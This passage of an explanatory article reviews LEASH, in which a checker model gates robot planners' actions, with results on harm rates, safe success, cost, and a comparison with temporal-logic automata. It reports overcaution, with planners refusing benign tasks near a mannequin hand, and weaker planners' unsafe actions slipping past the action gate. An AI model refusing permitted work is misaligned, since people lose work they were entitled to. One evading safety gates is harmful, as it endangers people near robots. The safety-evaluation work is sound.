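| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | not tested | not tested |
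| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

Harm fell for every planner. On the real arm, though, a planner that caused no harm in 13 runs could still have a true harm rate of about 20 percent.

The rise in safe success is harder to interpret because refusing a harmful request counts as a success. Without the 29 simulated tasks that the robot should refuse, GPT-6 Astra's safe success fell from 74.6 to 72.0 percent, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 66.1 to 68.8 percent. In the tasks where a safer plan was available, Astra's harm rate fell from 31.7 percent to zero but its safe success rose by only about three points, so most of the harmful runs had in effect become unfinished ones.

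A better checker might recover some of them. With GPT-6 Luna as the checker, Astra completed 88.4 percent of all simulated tasks safely and again caused no harm. But Luna took about 12 seconds per check, while Jev took 1.5 to 2 seconds.

With Jev, the average run for Astra and Sol took only 1.7 percent longer, rising from 245.2 to 249.3 seconds. The gates cost about half a cent of the 79 cents per run. Since a task can involve ten or more checks, the checks together must take longer than the four extra seconds. LEASH probably saves time elsewhere, for example by ending harmful tasks before the planner starts.

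### What the gates add

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gates, because LEASH also gives the planner the 13 rules and the baseline planners received none. Much of the improvement may come from the prompt. A planner with the rules but no gates would have been the obvious control. In simulation, Jev's task gate stopped only about half of the harmful requests, and Astra and Sol refused all the others. Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the safety comes from the planner.

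Their accuracy figures don't settle this either. With Astra and Sol, more than 99.9 percent of the actions that Jev approved were safe, but almost any gate would score well with a planner that rarely proposes anything harmful. Weaker planners test the gate harder, and with Luna, 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate. Nobody knows how many rejections were right, because the robot never carries out a rejected action.

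Planners can also be too cautious. The four that finished 11 tasks on the real arm all failed the same two, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a knife. Without LEASH, they declined both tasks and never moved the arm, although the hand was a mannequin's. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once.

### Unwritten hazards and written rules

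RoboRisk provides limited evidence about unwritten hazards because the 13 rules closely cover the hazards it tests. For example, one rule forbids carrying open containers of liquid over objects that must stay dry, which is the danger in the cup and laptop task. The baseline runs, which had no safety rules in the prompt, are better evidence. Astra still avoided harm in 88.8 percent of these runs in simulation, so current models do recognise many dangers that nobody has described to them.

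An automaton could also keep phones out of water by enforcing the rule G(not device_in_liquid). But the labelling function would have to classify a hair dryer as a device and soup as a liquid, which would probably require a model. Using an automaton therefore still requires judgement about the scene, but only about whether a proposition is true.

The automaton keeps track of past actions much better than LEASH's action gate, whose input is the last five actions, the current images and the robot's state. If the robot washed seven actions ago, that input may not show it when the planner proposes "Goto lab", but the automaton would still be in *washed*. The automaton also blocks "Goto lab" in *unwashed* every time, whereas a gate allows the action whenever the model's score exceeds the threshold.

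A gate that checks one action at a time may also let through a step that looks harmless but makes the task impossible, such as GPT-4's early visit to the green room in the seven-room drone task.

A robot could use both checks and carry out an action only if both allow it. The automaton would enforce the written rules, and the gate would check the scene for other dangers. The automaton's check would add almost no time to a planner that takes four minutes per task. False alarms would be the harder problem, because either check could block a good plan.
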